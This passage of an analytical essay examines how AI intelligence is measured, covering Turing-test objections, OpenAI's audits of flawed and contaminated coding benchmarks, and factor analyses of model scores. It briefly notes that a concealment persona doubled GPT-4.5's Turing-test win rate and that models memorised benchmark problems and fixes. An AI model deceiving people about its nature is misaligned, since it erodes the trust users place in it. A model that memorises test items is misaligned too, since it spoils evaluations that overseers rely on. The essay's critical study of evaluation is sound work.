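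In another reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar outputs can come from very different processes. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. This is a good reason not to trust agreement on final answers alone. It isn't an argument against judging by behaviour, however, because the misplaced confidence was also behaviour and showed up in a more careful behavioural test.

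They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is weak evidence about intelligence, since companies can be slow to adopt a capable system. They discounted AI's proofs of open mathematical problems partly because some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. This objection is now weaker, because AI systems have since proved much more famous results.

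### Moving the goalposts

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes a common complaint in its title. If the AI effect is why people lost interest in the Turing test, and they discounted conversation only because machines had mastered it, their reasons would be mere excuses. One way to check is to see which objections came first:

| Objection to the test | Published | What the three-party results add |
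|---|---|---|
| A stored table of replies could pass (Shannon and McCarthy) | 1956 | Little: no real machine could hold such a table |
| People credit simple programs with understanding (Weizenbaum) | 1966 | Some evidence against: interrogators usually caught ELIZA |
| Running a program isn't enough for understanding (Searle) | 1980 | Nothing: Searle assumed a perfect performance |
| Passing takes a human's experience of the world (French) | 1990 | Evidence against, at least for short games |
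| The game rewards concealment (Hayes and Ford) | 1995 | Support: a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate |

All of these objections are at least 30 years older than GPT-4.5's wins, so nobody invented them to avoid crediting a language model. But someone who considered the test decisive until 2025, and then adopted Searle's argument because a machine had passed, has still changed their standard to avoid crediting the machine.

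Dropping a test after a machine passes it can also be reasonable. In the earlier example, a pass raised the probability that a machine was intelligent from 10% to 40%, because the observer believed that only 10% of unintelligent machines pass. If the observer then learns that 50% of them do, the same result raises the probability from 10% to only about 12%, so the observer is right to trust the test less.

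This reasoning requires independent evidence that the machines that passed were unintelligent. There was plenty of evidence in the case of chess, because Deep Blue could beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else. Calling a machine unintelligent only because it is a machine would be an example of the AI effect.

The effect of the persona prompt on GPT-4.5's results in conversation tests is a good reason to stop using the win rate as a measure of intelligence. It isn't a reason to think GPT-4.5 unintelligent, since the model had the same abilities when it lost as when it won.

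Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse their opponents of lowering the standard for AGI by redefining it as success on benchmarks or as the ability to do economically useful work. They take Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition as the original standard. But Nilsson had proposed his employment test two years earlier, so the economic standard isn't simply a recent attempt to weaken the term.

Stating the standard in advance makes either kind of move harder. Marcus partly does this in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, where he offers to bet that no current system would come close to human performance on a carefully built test. He thinks such a test might cost $25 million to $50 million. An October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI raises the same problem. Scientific American reports that it requires an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel will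 need a definition, and its verdict will look suspect if it chooses one after seeing the system.

### When a benchmark stops working

Benchmarks can lack construct validity too. Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions or answers during training, reduces it. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so close to the highest achievable score that the test no longer separates them. Contamination, saturation and a lack of construct validity all became problems for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had used as a standard measure since 2024.

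Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model reads the report and the code, then writes a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. It audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

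The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct fixes. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name. A model could solve the problem, call its function something else and fail. Interrogators in the Turing test make a similar mistake when they reject an intelligent witness for having the wrong style.

The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best models were already within three points of that, so the benchmark was nearly saturated even though their scores seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

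OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, including competitors' models, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact change to the code. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores.

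OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. Some are instead too easy, with tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, but the reviewers considered this the main problem in fewer than 10% of tasks. The top models must therefore have passed some tasks whose requirements were hidden or misleading, perhaps by guessing well or remembering the answers, so high scores can also be misleading.

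### One general factor

Benchmarks might together measure general intelligence even if each one is flawed. Psychologists have a statistical version of this idea. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, was responsible. To measure its strength, researchers can calculate the first principal component, the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation.

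Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to language models. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58% of the scores were missing. Krakauer also reports an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac with a much larger sample.

| Sample | Benchmarks | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
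| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, adjusted for release date | 5 | 77% |
| 8 models, March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 92% |
| 7 models, April to September 2024 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 models, from September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The adjustment for release date matters because newer models tend to be better at everything, which by itself makes scores on different benchmarks rise together. The factor is still strong after the adjustment, so models that score well for their date on one benchmark usually do so on the others.

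Krakauer suggests that the factor has been weakening as developers build more specialised models. The evidence for this is thin, because the figure of 64% comes from only four models, and with so few, even random scores would often give a first component that explains more than 50% of the variance. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to the whole collection, the factor never explained less than 90% of the variance on the same four benchmarks.

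Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation, but removing the factor would produce about the same average without any. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so once it is gone, a model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high score on one benchmark must be offset by lower scores on others. With five benchmarks that vary about equally, this produces an average correlation of −0.25. The pattern of correlations might still be evidence of specialisation, because competition mathematics and graduate-level science continued to go together, as did school arithmetic and coding.

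A strong factor doesn't show that one mental capacity causes the scores. Models have similar designs and training text, and a developer with more computing power can improve every score at once. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence."

A strong common factor also doesn't show that any model is general. If each new model improved equally at five tasks but none could do a sixth, the factor would still be very strong. None of Krakauer's five core benchmarks tests whether a model can store new memories, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

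### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They think intelligence tests rest on three assumptions: that we want systems that do many things, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the scores. They keep only the first. As evidence, they point out that models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles don't always do better when people compare chatbots' answers, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text.

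They define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from some range. To show that the other assumptions are unnecessary, they imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot for all three games and succeeds. Another picks handball and badminton as the fixed set, and the robot fails at polo. The second engineer fails because of a bad choice of games, and a fixed set that included polo would have worked just as well.

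The definition is also very close to Legg and Hutter's. Both average a system's performance over many tasks, but Legg and Hutter give simpler tasks more weight and call the result intelligence. Dhar and colleagues say only that the tasks should be diverse and representative, not what they should represent. A different range of tasks can therefore reverse the ranking of two models, just as a different reference machine can in Legg and Hutter's measure.

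Later in the paper they reject averages, because two models with the same average can fail on quite different tasks. Instead, they arrange tasks by difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes across the levels of difficulty. Ranking models by this measure gives strange results. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 4 has a generality of about 0.43, although it solves all the same tasks and many more.

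The second measure, which comes from work by Hernández-Orallo and others, is based on the sensible idea that a system with modest but even abilities may be more general than one that solves some hard problems and fails easy ones. But an evaluation that uses this idea has to report ability separately from generality.

Dhar and colleagues also offer a proof that testing on more tasks gives a more reliable estimate. They are right, but they overstate how much extra questions on each task help. With a million questions on each of four tasks, we could measure a model's performance on those four very precisely, but we would be almost as unsure as before about its performance on a fifth.

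They say that assuming intelligence is a real property adds nothing useful to evaluation. Krakauer's results give some reason to keep a weaker version of the assumption. If scores on different benchmarks are correlated, a model's scores on four of them help predict its score on the fifth, whatever the cause of the correlation. The prediction becomes less reliable as tasks differ more from those already tested, and a measure of generality is supposed to cover unfamiliar tasks.
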